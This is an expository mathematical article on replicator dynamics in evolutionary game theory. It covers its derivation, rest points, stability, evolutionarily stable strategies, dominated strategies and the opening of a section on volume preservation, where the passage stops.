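# Replicator dynamics and volume preservation in evolutionary game theory

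## The replicator equation and the terms needed to read it

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members behave in different ways, where the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. Biologists started it in the 1970s to explain animal conflicts, and economists and computer scientists later adopted it as a theory of how people and algorithms learn. Its standard model is the replicator equation, a differential equation in which the relative growth rate of a strategy's share of the population equals the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. The motion the equation produces is called replicator dynamics.

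Much of the theory concerns whether this motion settles down, and if so, where. For mixtures of strategies, the answer depends on a kind of volume. When separate populations play against each other, the equation may stretch or bend a set of starting states as it moves them, but the set's volume stays constant under a suitable measure, so the whole set cannot converge to one mixed state. Volume is not preserved in general when a single population plays against itself, or in simulations that advance in steps.

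### Payoffs, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, a finite list of options for each player (the pure strategies), and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. With two players, the payoffs fit in a table called the payoff matrix. In Matching Pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

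| Matching Pennies | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Player 1: Tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A coordination game pays both players for matching, much as two drivers both gain from keeping to the same side of the road.

| Coordination game | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Heads | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Player 1: Tails | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |

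Rock-Paper-Scissors has three strategies and is symmetric between the players, so specifying the payoff to the row strategy is enough. A win gives a payoff of w, a loss gives −l and a tie gives 0, where w and l are positive.

| Rock-Paper-Scissors | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −l | w |
| Paper | w | 0 | −l |
| Scissors | −l | w | 0 |

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the probabilities add up to one. If x is player 1's mixed strategy, y is player 2's, and A is the matrix of player 1's payoffs, then player 1's pure strategy i earns (Ay)ᵢ on average, the sum of the entries of row i weighted by the probabilities in y. Player 1's overall average payoff is x·Ay, the average of these payoffs weighted by x. The same notation describes a population if xᵢ is the fraction of its members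 who use strategy i.

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) defines a best reply to y as a strategy that no other strategy beats against y. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other. Matching Pennies has exactly one, in which both players play fifty-fifty. If player 1 shows Heads more than half the time, player 2 does best by always playing Tails, but then player 1 should switch to Tails, and player 2 to Heads. The coordination game has three equilibria: both Heads, both Tails, and both fifty-fifty. The two pure ones are strict Nash equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone earns less (here the payoff drops from +1 to −1). At fifty-fifty, a player who deviates alone loses nothing. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only equilibrium gives each strategy a third, and all three strategies then earn (w − l)/3.

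### From growth rates to shares

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the definition doesn't describe how players would reach one. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, modeled how strategy use changes over time by treating payoff as reproductive success. Each individual in their model uses one pure strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring, and the number of individuals using each strategy grows or shrinks exponentially.

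Let nᵢ be the number of individuals using strategy i, N the size of the whole population, and rᵢ the growth rate of type i. A prime marks the rate of change over time. Then

nᵢ' = rᵢnᵢ.

Adding this up over all types gives N' = RN, where R is the average growth rate, each rᵢ weighted by the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N. The quotient rule does the rest:

xᵢ' = nᵢ'/N − nᵢN'/N² = xᵢ(rᵢ − R).

The population size has dropped out. Now let payoff stand in for growth rate. If individuals meet at random and play a game with matrix A, type i earns (Ax)ᵢ, and the result is the one-population replicator equation:

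xᵢ' = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

In a Rock-Paper-Scissors population of 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors, with w = 2 and l = 1, Rock earns −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, Paper earns 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and Scissors earns −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1. The population average is 0.31. So Rock's share changes at the rate 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.31) = −0.105, Paper's at +0.147 and Scissors' at −0.042. The three rates sum to zero because the shares always add up to one.

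The step from payoff to growth rate is the least secure part of the derivation. Taylor and Jonker called exponential growth the simplest hypothesis and accepted that other growth models might lead to other notions of stability. The equation also treats the shares as smooth functions of time. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that this requires either an infinitely large population or reading xᵢ as an expected value.

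Only differences between payoffs affect the motion. If every strategy earns one unit more against Rock, the average rises by the same amount as each individual payoff, and the extra unit cancels. In *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) showed that multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number changes the speed of the motion but not its path. They also noted that when the matrix is symmetric, so that both partners in a meeting always earn the same, the equation coincides with an older model of selection among variants of a gene.

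The replicator equation also arises when strategies spread by imitation rather than inheritance. *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2014) describes a population in which each player occasionally compares payoffs with another player chosen at random. If the other earns more, the first player copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gain. The net flow from users of j to users of i is then xᵢxⱼ multiplied by the difference in payoffs, i's minus j's, and it is negative when j earns more. Summing over all j gives xᵢ times the excess of i's payoff over the average, which is the replicator equation.

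### Two populations and more

In many conflicts the two sides come from different groups: predators and prey, buyers and sellers. A second paper in the same series, by Schuster, Sigmund and Hofbauer (1981), took up contests between two animal populations in which no animal plays against a member of its own group. The growth argument carries over. Each population has its own head count and its own average, and the other population sets its payoffs. With A for the payoffs of the first population and B for those of the second (each side's own strategies as the rows), the equations are

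xᵢ' = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

yⱼ' = yⱼ[(Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx].

The multi-population form for any number of players follows the same pattern. In *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024), the payoff of a strategy to player i depends on the other players' mixtures, and the strategy's share grows at a relative rate equal to that payoff minus player i's average payoff.

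With two strategies per side, a single number describes each population. Let x be the probability that player 1 shows Heads and y the probability that player 2 does. If player 1's Heads earns a and Tails earns b, the average is xa + (1 − x)b, so Heads exceeds the average by (1 − x)(a − b), and therefore x' = x(1 − x)(a − b). In Matching Pennies Heads earns player 1 the amount y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 and Tails earns the negative of that, which makes the gap 2(2y − 1). For player 2 the gap is −2(2x − 1). The equations are

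x' = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

y' = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Suppose player 1 leans towards Heads, with x = 0.8, while player 2 is at y = 0.5. Then x' = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0 = 0, because Heads and Tails do equally well for player 1 against a fifty-fifty opponent. Player 2 does better with Tails and drifts towards it, at a rate of y' = −2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3. After a tenth of a time unit, y is about 0.47 and x begins to fall, at a rate of about 0.019. With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the state moves clockwise around the centre, through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), and returns to its starting point.

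Biologists encountered the same dynamics in the "battle of the sexes", a game in which males either court faithfully or philander and females are either coy or fast. Hofbauer (1996) reviews this game as the model case in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* and finds the same closed loops around the mixed equilibrium.

The coordination game differs from Matching Pennies in one sign. Its second equation is y' = +2y(1 − y)(2x − 1), so from the same starting point y rises at a rate of 0.3 instead of falling. This gives Player 1 reason to play Heads even more often, and both players converge to Heads.

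### Ratios of shares, and a learner who keeps score

Dividing the replicator equation by xᵢ shows that the logarithm of a share grows at exactly the strategy's excess payoff. Now subtract the same statement for strategy j. The average payoff appears in both and cancels:

(log(xᵢ/xⱼ))' = payoff of i − payoff of j.

So the logarithm of the ratio of two strategies' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, and other strategies affect it only through those payoffs. Hofbauer treats this law as equivalent to the whole replicator equation. Multiplying the law by xⱼ and summing over j recovers that equation. The right-hand side becomes the payoff of i minus the average payoff, and the left-hand side becomes xᵢ'/xᵢ, because the shares add up to one and so the xⱼ' sum to zero.

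Learning theory arrives at the same law from a different starting point. Consider one player in a repeated game who keeps a running score for each strategy, namely the total payoff that the strategy has earned or would have earned so far. At each moment the player chooses strategy i with probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

xᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (sum of exp(scoreⱼ) over all j).

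Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator, so log(xᵢ/xⱼ) = scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ. Each score changes at a rate equal to its strategy's current payoff. The log-ratio therefore changes at the difference between the two payoffs, and the learner follows the replicator equation exactly. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm* (2026) presents the dynamics in this form, as an accumulator of payoffs followed by exponential weighting.

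In the Matching Pennies example, x = 0.8 means that player 1's score for Heads exceeds the score for Tails by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Player 2's scores are equal, but the score for Heads is falling by 0.6 per unit of time and the score for Tails is rising by 0.6. The Heads score minus the Tails score therefore changes at a rate of −1.2, and multiplying by y(1 − y) = 0.25 gives the same −0.3 as before.

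Exponential weighting is popular because it limits regret, the difference between what the best single fixed strategy would have earned over a period and what the player earned. Legacci and colleagues give the known bound for continuous time, which is the logarithm of the number of strategies for a player who starts with equal weights. In Matching Pennies, regret therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however long the game lasts. The bound applies to total payoffs, so the player's probabilities of choosing each strategy can keep circling.

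The replicator equation also describes how beliefs change. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, treat the shares as an agent's degrees of belief in rival hypotheses and excess payoff as the rate at which evidence for a hypothesis builds up.

These equivalences hold when time is continuous and payoffs are noiseless. Mertikopoulos and Viossat compare how random payoff shocks affect growing populations and learners. In a growing population, where a hard winter harms everyone using the same strategy, a strategy that is best on average can still die out if its payoffs vary much more than its rivals' do. For a learner who adds up noisy payoffs, the noise averages out, and a strategy that is always best in expectation takes over. According to Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins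 of the replicator dynamics*, reproduction, imitation and exponential weighting share one continuous limit but can behave very differently when time steps are long. The discrete-time version of exponential weighting is called the multiplicative weights update (MWU).

### Orbits, rest points and attraction

An orbit is the path that the state traces out from a given start. A rest point is a state at which every share stands still. Hofbauer and Sigmund distinguish several things that can happen near one:

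- A rest point is stable if orbits that begin close enough to it stay close for all later time.
- It is attracting if every orbit that begins in some neighbourhood converges to it.
- It is asymptotically stable if it is both. Hofbauer and Sigmund use "attractor" for the same thing, and extend the word to whole sets, such as a closed loop that draws in the orbits around it.

The centre of Matching Pennies is stable but not asymptotically stable. An orbit that starts a hundredth away from it keeps circling at about that distance. The coordination game, in either form of the equation, has asymptotically stable states at all-Heads and all-Tails. Its fifty-fifty state is an unstable rest point, because some arbitrarily small deviations from it grow. Terms differ in the older literature, where Taylor and Jonker use "stable" for what later papers call "attracting".

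Every pure state is a rest point, including ones that no sensible player would choose. If all of population 1 and all of population 2 show Heads in Matching Pennies, player 2 is losing every round, yet nothing moves, since there is no user of Tails to multiply or to copy. This is one case of a more general property. Integrating the law for log-shares gives

xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(0) × exp(total excess payoff of i up to time t).

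Payoffs in a finite game are bounded, so the exponential is positive and finite at every finite time. Multiplying the initial share by it therefore keeps a zero share at zero and a positive share positive. In Matching Pennies the excess payoff never drops below −2, so a share of 0.2 is at least 0.2 × e⁻², about 0.027, one time unit later.

The interior of the state space is the set of states in which every strategy has a positive share, and a face is the set of states from which some given strategies are missing. The formula makes both invariant, so an orbit that starts in the interior or on a face stays there. Extinction in this model means that an interior orbit approaches a face as time goes to infinity. As Hofbauer notes, the invariance of faces amounts biologically to assuming no mutation. The model therefore does not cover experiments in which subjects try out abandoned strategies.

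### One population or several

The one-population and multi-population forms look almost alike but behave differently. In a single population, the log-ratio of Rock to Paper changes at rate (Ax)₁ − (Ax)₂, which depends on the population's own mixture x. With two populations, the rate is (Ay)₁ − (Ay)₂, which depends only on the other population's mixture y. Because a population's own mixture doesn't affect how fast its log-ratios change, the dynamics with two or more populations preserve volume in log-ratio coordinates (each strategy's share compared with one reference strategy, on a logarithmic scale), whatever the game. In one population, whether the dynamics preserve volume depends on the payoff matrix.

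Rock-Paper-Scissors with w > l shows how the one-population and two-population equations differ. A single population playing itself spirals into the centre, where each strategy has a share of one third, from every interior starting point. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit this result to Christopher Zeeman. If two separate populations play each other and begin in identical states, they remain identical, and each follows the one-population equation towards the centre. If they begin slightly apart, then near the centre the difference between them grows as fast as their common deviation from the centre shrinks, so they converge to the centre only if they start identical. With w = 2 and l = 1, the common deviation halves about every 4.2 time units, and the difference doubles in the same time.

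*Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (2026) classifies the interior rest points of games between two populations with two strategies each, where payoffs are random and come only from interactions between the populations. An interior rest point exists with probability 1/4. It is either a centre, surrounded by closed orbits as in Matching Pennies, or a saddle, which orbits approach along one direction and leave along another, as in the coordination game. Neither type attracts all nearby orbits. According to *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019), with any number of populations, only strict Nash equilibria are asymptotically stable, and in a strict equilibrium each population uses a single strategy.

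Which form of the replicator equation applies depends on who meets whom, which is not determined by the payoff table alone. For example, an animal that owns a territory this year may be an intruder next year, so owners and intruders make up one population, in which a strategy is a pair of instructions, one for each role. Hofbauer and Sigmund apply the one-population equation to such pairs. In games with two options per role and a cyclic pattern of best replies, they find that orbits can close up, spiral inwards or spiral outwards, depending on how strongly an individual's behaviour as owner is associated with its behaviour as intruder.

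## Finding the rest points and deciding which ones attract

Once an analyst has chosen the right form of the equation, much of the remaining work is algebra, though every step can mislead. The analyst first finds the rest points, which are the mixtures in which every strategy in use earns the same payoff. Near each one, a linear equation approximates the replicator equation, and its solutions usually show whether nearby orbits return. If the linear equation doesn't settle this, the analyst looks for a function of the state that only rises, or only falls, along every orbit.

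### Equal payoffs, one support at a time

The support of a state is the set of strategies with a positive share. A state is at rest exactly when all the strategies in its support earn the same payoff. Strategies outside the support may earn anything, because a share of zero stays at zero. We can find all the rest points by taking each possible support in turn, setting the payoffs of its strategies equal, solving, and keeping the solutions that give every strategy in the support a positive share.

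Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, uses a one-population example named after Zeeman that has rest points of nearly every kind.

| Zeeman's game | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The three pure states are always rest points. If only strategies 1 and 3 are in use, they earn −4x₃ and −x₁, which are equal at (4/5, 0, 1/5). Strategies 2 and 3 alone earn 5x₃ and 3x₂, which are equal at (0, 5/8, 3/8). Strategies 1 and 2 alone earn 6x₂ and −3x₁, which no positive shares make equal. With all three in use, payoffs are equal when each strategy has a share of one third, so the game has six rest points.

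A rest point is also a Nash equilibrium if no unused strategy would earn more than the strategies in use. At (4/5, 0, 1/5), the strategies in use earn −0.8 and strategy 2 would earn −1.4, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. At (0, 5/8, 3/8), the strategies in use earn 1.875 and strategy 1 would earn 2.25, so the point is not a Nash equilibrium. All-1 is the only pure state that is a Nash equilibrium, and it is strict.

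With two populations, setting the payoffs of one population's strategies equal gives an equation for the other population's mixture. In Matching Pennies, making Heads and Tails equally good for player 1 fixes y, player 2's mixture, but leaves x, player 1's own mixture, free.

### What happens just beside a rest point

Suppose that the population is at an interior rest point x* and some disturbance moves it to x* + z. The entries of z add up to zero, because the shares still add up to one. All strategies earn the same at x*, so only the change in payoffs, Az, sets the state moving again. Dropping terms of second order in z leaves

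zᵢ' = xᵢ*[(Az)ᵢ − x*·Az].

The solutions of such a linear equation consist of terms that grow or shrink like e^(λt), where each λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix on the right-hand side. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs a ± bi, for which the deviation rotates at b radians per unit of time while its size changes like e^(at). If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the rest point is asymptotically stable and nearby orbits approach it exponentially fast. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the rest point is unstable.

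In Rock-Paper-Scissors the centre has xᵢ* = 1/3, and the term x*·Az is zero because every column of the payoff matrix has the same sum. That leaves z' = Az/3. Let |z|² be the sum of the squared deviations, which changes at the rate (2/3) z·Az. In z·Az, each pair of strategies contributes the product of its two deviations times w − l. The three products add up to −|z|²/2, since the deviations sum to zero. Therefore

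z·Az = −(w − l)|z|²/2,

and the distance |z| changes at a relative rate of (l − w)/6. This is the real part of both eigenvalues, which in full are (l − w)/6 ± i(w + l)/(2√3).

With w = 2 and l = 1, the eigenvalues are −1/6 ± 0.87i. Near the centre, each loop takes about 7.3 time units and ends at about 30% of its starting distance from the centre. With w = 1 and l = 2, the rotation is the same but the real part is +1/6, so each loop near the centre is more than three times as wide as the last. Whether the centre attracts or repels therefore depends on whether a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts.

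A rest point on a face has one further eigenvalue for each missing strategy. Hofbauer and Sigmund identify this eigenvalue as the strategy's excess payoff, the amount by which its payoff when rare would exceed the population average. At all-Rock, the eigenvalue is w for Paper and −l for Scissors, so Paper can invade but Scissors can't. At all-Heads in the one-population coordination game, the eigenvalue is −2, so a small group of Tails players dies out like e^(−2t).

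Software that differentiates the equation in all n shares returns one eigenvalue too many. Sandholm warns that only deviations that sum to zero matter for stability. The extra eigenvalue corresponds to changes in the total of the shares, and it equals minus the average payoff at the rest point. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 2 and l = 1, subtracting 1 from every payoff doesn't change the motion, but it moves the extra eigenvalue from −1/3 to +2/3. Anyone who counts that eigenvalue will wrongly conclude that the centre repels, when it actually attracts.

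Stability is harder to determine when every eigenvalue is purely imaginary, because only the terms that linearisation drops could then push an orbit inwards or outwards, and they can do either. In Matching Pennies, if u and v are the deviations of x and y from one half, the linear equations are u' = v and v' = −u, with eigenvalues ±i and circular solutions. Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l = 1 has eigenvalues ±0.58i at the centre, and its interior orbits are closed loops. If the reward for winning instead rises as the population moves off centre, so that w = 1 + |z|², the eigenvalues stay the same but every interior orbit spirals in. With w = 1 − |z|², the orbits spiral out.

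Mixed rest points of two populations often have this problem. Each population's log-ratios change at rates that depend only on the other population, so reversing the sign of one population's deviation turns a solution that grows like e^(λt) into one that shrinks like e^(−λt). Eigenvalues at an interior rest point therefore come in pairs, λ and −λ. In the coordination game they are +1 and −1, which makes the fifty-fifty state a saddle. An interior rest point can be stable only if its eigenvalues are all imaginary, and even that is weak evidence of stability. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that, for three strategies per side, an analysis of the higher-order terms shows that interior equilibria are generically unstable.

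### The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory

Eigenvalues must be calculated separately for each game, but some facts hold in all games. Hofbauer and Sigmund collect four of these, known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Each links Nash equilibria to the dynamics, and the converse of each is false.

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. If one strategy in use earned less than another, its users would gain by switching, so at a Nash equilibrium all strategies in use earn the same and their shares stay constant. Not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, all-Rock is at rest, like every pure state, but a player would gain by switching to Paper.

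Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and so is every rest point that some interior orbit converges to. Sandholm proves both facts with one argument. If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some unused strategy would earn more than the average there. Payoffs vary continuously, so the strategy's payoff exceeds the average by more than some positive number k throughout a neighbourhood of the point. While an interior orbit remains in that neighbourhood, the strategy's share grows at least as fast as e^(kt). No share can exceed one, so the orbit must leave, however small the share was at first, and the rest point is therefore unstable. The orbit can't converge to the rest point either, because the share would have to shrink to zero, but it grows whenever the orbit is in the neighbourhood. The argument also covers other imitation rules in which strategies with higher payoffs have higher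 relative growth rates.

Orbits can take a long time to leave an unstable rest point. In Zeeman's game, the rest point (0, 5/8, 3/8) attracts orbits along its edge, but strategy 1 has an excess payoff of 0.375 there. If one individual in a million uses strategy 1, its share takes about 25 time units to reach 1%, so a simulation that stops after 10 will seem to have settled at an equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium need not be stable. The fifty-fifty state of the coordination game and the centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2 are both Nash equilibria, and both repel. A Nash equilibrium also need not be the limit of any interior orbit. Suppose strategy 1 earns 1 against both strategies, while strategy 2 earns 1 against strategy 1 and 2 against itself. All-1 is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone switcher gains nothing. But strategy 2 earns x₂ more than strategy 1, so every interior orbit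 goes to all-2.

The result about limits applies only to orbits that converge, and some interior orbits do not. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2, every interior orbit except the one resting at the centre approaches the boundary and follows the edges from corner to corner without settling.

Strict Nash equilibria attract. Near a strict equilibrium, every other strategy earns less than the equilibrium strategy by at least some k > 0, so the ratio of its share to the equilibrium strategy's share shrinks at least as fast as e^(−kt). This holds for any number of populations. In one population, a state can also attract without being a strict equilibrium, as the mixed centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors does when w = 2 and l = 1. When separate populations play each other, a single state attracts only if it is a strict equilibrium.

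The replicator equation can be used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. Hofbauer and Sigmund add immigration at a small rate ε for each of the n strategies, and matching emigration to keep the frequencies summing to one. By a fixed-point theorem, the modified equation has an interior rest point, where strategy i has an excess payoff of nε − ε/xᵢ, which is less than nε. As ε shrinks to zero, these rest points accumulate at some state where no strategy has a positive excess payoff, which makes that state a Nash equilibrium.

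### Mixtures that resist mutants

In a single population, a rest point can attract without being a strict equilibrium. Sandholm traces a weaker condition to the biologists Maynard Smith and Price, who considered a population in which everyone plays a strategy p, possibly a mixed one, except for a few mutants who play q. The strategy p is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every mutant strategy q, q does no better against p than p does against itself. If q does equally well against p, then p must also do better against q than q does against itself.

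For the dynamics, a different statement of the same condition is more useful. When mutants are a small fraction of the population, the average payoff lies between what p earns and what q earns, so p beats the mutants exactly when it beats the average. Every state near p is a mixture of p and some q. A strategy p is therefore an ESS when

p·Ax > x·Ax for every state x close to p, other than p itself.

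The quantity that falls is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

V(x) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/xᵢ),

with the sum running over the strategies in the support of p. It is zero at x = p and positive at every other state. Along an orbit, log xᵢ changes at the rate of strategy i's excess payoff, so

V' = −Σ pᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax] = −(p·Ax − x·Ax).

Near an ESS the last bracket is positive, so V falls. If c is small enough, every state with V < c lies where the ESS condition holds, and an orbit that starts with V < c stays in this region because V decreases along it. V can't level off at a positive value, because between its starting value and that value it falls at no less than some fixed positive rate, so it would drop past that value in finite time. Therefore V tends to zero and the orbit converges to p.

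Hofbauer and Sigmund state the 1979 result using a product of powers of the shares, which rises along orbits and whose logarithm is −V plus a constant. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) states that an interior state p is an ESS exactly when the divergence V falls along all nearby orbits. Fryer's *The Kullback-Leibler Divergence as a Lyapunov Function for Incentive Based Game Dynamics* (2012) extends the argument to a wider class of dynamics and gives sufficient conditions for stability under them.

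When p is interior the formula simplifies to V' = z·Az, where z = x − p can be of any size. For Rock-Paper-Scissors, the earlier calculation then gives

V' = −(w − l)|z|²/2

everywhere in the interior. Take the population of 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors with w = 2 and l = 1. Here V is 0.070 and falls at a rate of 0.023. Whenever w > l, all interior orbits reach the centre, which is more than the eigenvalues could establish. When w < l, V keeps growing, and orbits head for the boundary. When w = l, V is constant, and this settles the case that imaginary eigenvalues left open. In the altered game with l = 1 and w = 1 + |z|², V falls at the rate |z|⁴/2, which is why its orbits spiral in despite the imaginary eigenvalues.

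*Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) develops a general theory from this sign condition. It calls a game stable when z·Az ≤ 0 for every deviation z that sums to zero, with a corresponding condition for nonlinear payoffs. When people switch strategies in such a game, the payoff of the strategy they join rises by no more than the payoff of the one they leave. Every one-population game with an interior ESS is stable, and so are wars of attrition, in which two rivals wait for a prize and the more patient one takes it. In stable games, the set of Nash equilibria attracts every starting state under several adjustment rules other than the replicator equation, including one in which people switch to a current best reply.

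The replicator equation needs the strict inequality to converge to a mixed equilibrium. In the borderline case, where z·Az is always zero, it has constants of motion and doesn't converge, while the best-reply rule still does. So the long-run prediction for Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l depends on how people adjust. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that games between separate populations can never satisfy the strict inequality. Reversing one population's deviation reverses the sign of the whole expression, so if the expression can never be positive, it must always be zero.

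A state can attract without being an ESS. The centre of Zeeman's game has eigenvalues −1/3 ± 0.47i, so it attracts. All strategies tie against the centre mixture, but strategy 1 earns 0 against itself while the mixture earns −4/3 against strategy 1, so the mixture isn't an ESS. If every member of the population plays the mixture, mutants who play strategy 1 spread until they take over. If instead a third of the members use each pure strategy, extra users of strategy 1 also change what strategies 2 and 3 earn, and the state spirals back to the centre.

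Hofbauer and Sigmund make the difference precise by citing a theorem that p is an ESS exactly when the average strategy returns to p whatever pure or mixed types make up the population. According to *Periodic orbits in deterministic discrete-time evolutionary game dynamics* (2022), evolutionary and asymptotic stability coincide only in two-strategy games. A rest point can attract even if it is not an ESS, and even if a candidate Lyapunov function fails. In Zeeman's game, the divergence from the centre rises at some states arbitrarily close to it, but nearby orbits still converge to it.

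With several populations, Sandholm distinguishes two versions of the ESS definition. The first requires incumbents to do better than invaders in total across the populations, and the second requires them to do better in at least one population. Doubling one population's payoffs can change which states satisfy the first version. When nobody plays against their own population, both versions admit only pure states. For a pure ESS, *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) adds the divergences of the two populations to get a function that falls over time. In the coordination game, with x and y the shares of Heads, the sum is V = −log x − log y. Its rate of change is −2(1 − x)(2y − 1) − 2(1 − y)(2x − 1), which is negative whenever both shares exceed one half, except when both equal one.

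When a game has infinitely many strategies, as when a firm can set any price, there is no single way to define how close two populations are. *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics* (Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma, 2024) relates Nash equilibria to stability in such games under several measures of distance.

### When both sides earn the same

If both partners in every meeting receive the same payoff, the average payoff rises along every orbit. For one population the payoff matrix is symmetric, so the average x·Ax changes at twice the rate x'·Ax. Substituting the replicator equation gives

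(x·Ax)' = 2 Σ xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]²,

which is twice the variance of payoffs across the population. In the coordination game with 60% Heads, Heads earns 0.2 and Tails −0.2. The average is 0.04, the variance is 0.0384, and the average rises at 0.0768 per unit of time. For two populations the rate is the variance in one population plus the variance in the other. At x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, player 1's two options tie while player 2's earn 0.6 and −0.6, so the common payoff rises from zero at a rate of 0.36.

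The variance is zero only at rest points, which rules out cycles. Payoffs are bounded, so the average must level off, and every orbit approaches a set of rest points. If the rest points are isolated, each orbit converges to one of them. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that for one population the attracting states are exactly the strict local maxima of the average payoff, which here are exactly the ESSs.

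These maxima are usually pure, and with two populations they always are. With two populations, the common payoff is linear in each population's own mixture, so a mixed population can shift in some direction without lowering the payoff, and a mixed state can't be a strict maximum. A single population can have a mixed maximum. Suppose both partners earn 1 if they choose different sides of a coin and 0 otherwise. A single population with a share x of Heads earns 2x(1 − x) on average and converges to fifty-fifty. Two separate populations playing the same game usually end with one all Heads and the other all Tails.

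A population's average payoff can keep rising and still end up below the best possible value. If matching on strategy 1 pays 3, matching on strategy 2 pays 1 and mismatches pay nothing, strategy 1 spreads only if its share starts above 25%. Below that, the population moves toward everyone playing strategy 2 and stays there, with an average payoff of 1 instead of 3.

*The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic* (Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar, 2008) gives a short proof of Akin's theorem that, in these games, the replicator equation follows the steepest route up the payoff surface, provided that distance is measured so that changes in rare strategies count more than changes in common ones. The theorem also holds for the wider class of potential games, in which each strategy's payoff is the slope of a single function of the state in that strategy's direction. In a two-population game,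 the players' payoffs need not be identical. Hofbauer and Sigmund allow player 2's payoffs to be a positive multiple of player 1's, and each side's payoffs may include a term that depends only on what the other side does. These results assume continuous time, since a rule that moves in large steps can jump over a peak.

### Strategies that always do worse

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, earns more in every state. Under the replicator equation, such strategies die out along every interior orbit, whether or not the orbit converges. If strategy j always beats strategy i by at least c, then by the log-ratio law xᵢ/xⱼ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). Since xⱼ is at most one, xᵢ tends to zero. If the dominating strategy is a mixture p, the same argument works with log xᵢ − Σ pⱼ log xⱼ in place of the log-ratio. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that the result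 also holds for repeated elimination. Once a dominated strategy is rare enough, any strategy that was undominated only because of it also declines.

The conclusion applies only in the long run. Suppose strategy 1 always earns 1, strategy 2 always earns 2, and strategy 3 earns 4 against strategy 2 and nothing otherwise. Strategy 2 dominates strategy 1. But if one in a million players starts with strategy 2 and the rest are split equally between strategies 1 and 3, strategy 1 holds about 96% of the population after ten time units, because it has driven out strategy 3 and strategy 2 is still rare. Strategy 2 overtakes it about three time units later.

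Strictness also matters, because a weakly dominated strategy can survive. Suppose that player 1's Top and Bottom earn the same against Left, and Top earns 1 less against Right, while player 2 always earns 1 less from Right than from Left. If both sides start at fifty-fifty, the share of Right at time t is 1/(1 + e^t), and the total payoff that Top loses relative to Bottom over all time is log 2. The ratio of Top to Bottom therefore falls from 1 toward 1/2, so the share of player 1's population playing Top approaches one third.

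Under other plausible rules, even strictly dominated strategies can survive. Sandholm and colleagues took Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 2 and l = 3 and added a fourth strategy, Twin, that always earns 0.1 less than Scissors. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of Twin to Scissors falls tenfold every 23 time units. Under the projection dynamic, payoffs determine a share's absolute growth rather than its relative growth, and an orbit can reach a face and leave it again. They proved that, under this dynamic, states near a certain closed loop end up on it, and Twin's share then swings between zero and about 36% indefinitely.

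## Checking whether the dynamics preserve volume

A divergence calculation shows whether the volume of a set of starting states grows or shrinks under the dynamics, and it covers the whole interior at once. Eigenvalues describe the motion only near one rest point, and a function that decreases along every orbit exists only for some games. For separate populations, the proof that log-ratio volume stays constant in every finite game takes only a few lines. With other measures of volume, or when a population plays against itself, whether volume is preserved depends on the payoffs.

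### Divergence and Liouville's theorem

Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the state of a system that moves according to z' = F(z). The Jacobian of F is the table of its partial derivatives, with ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ in row i and column j. The divergence of F is the sum of the diagonal entries:
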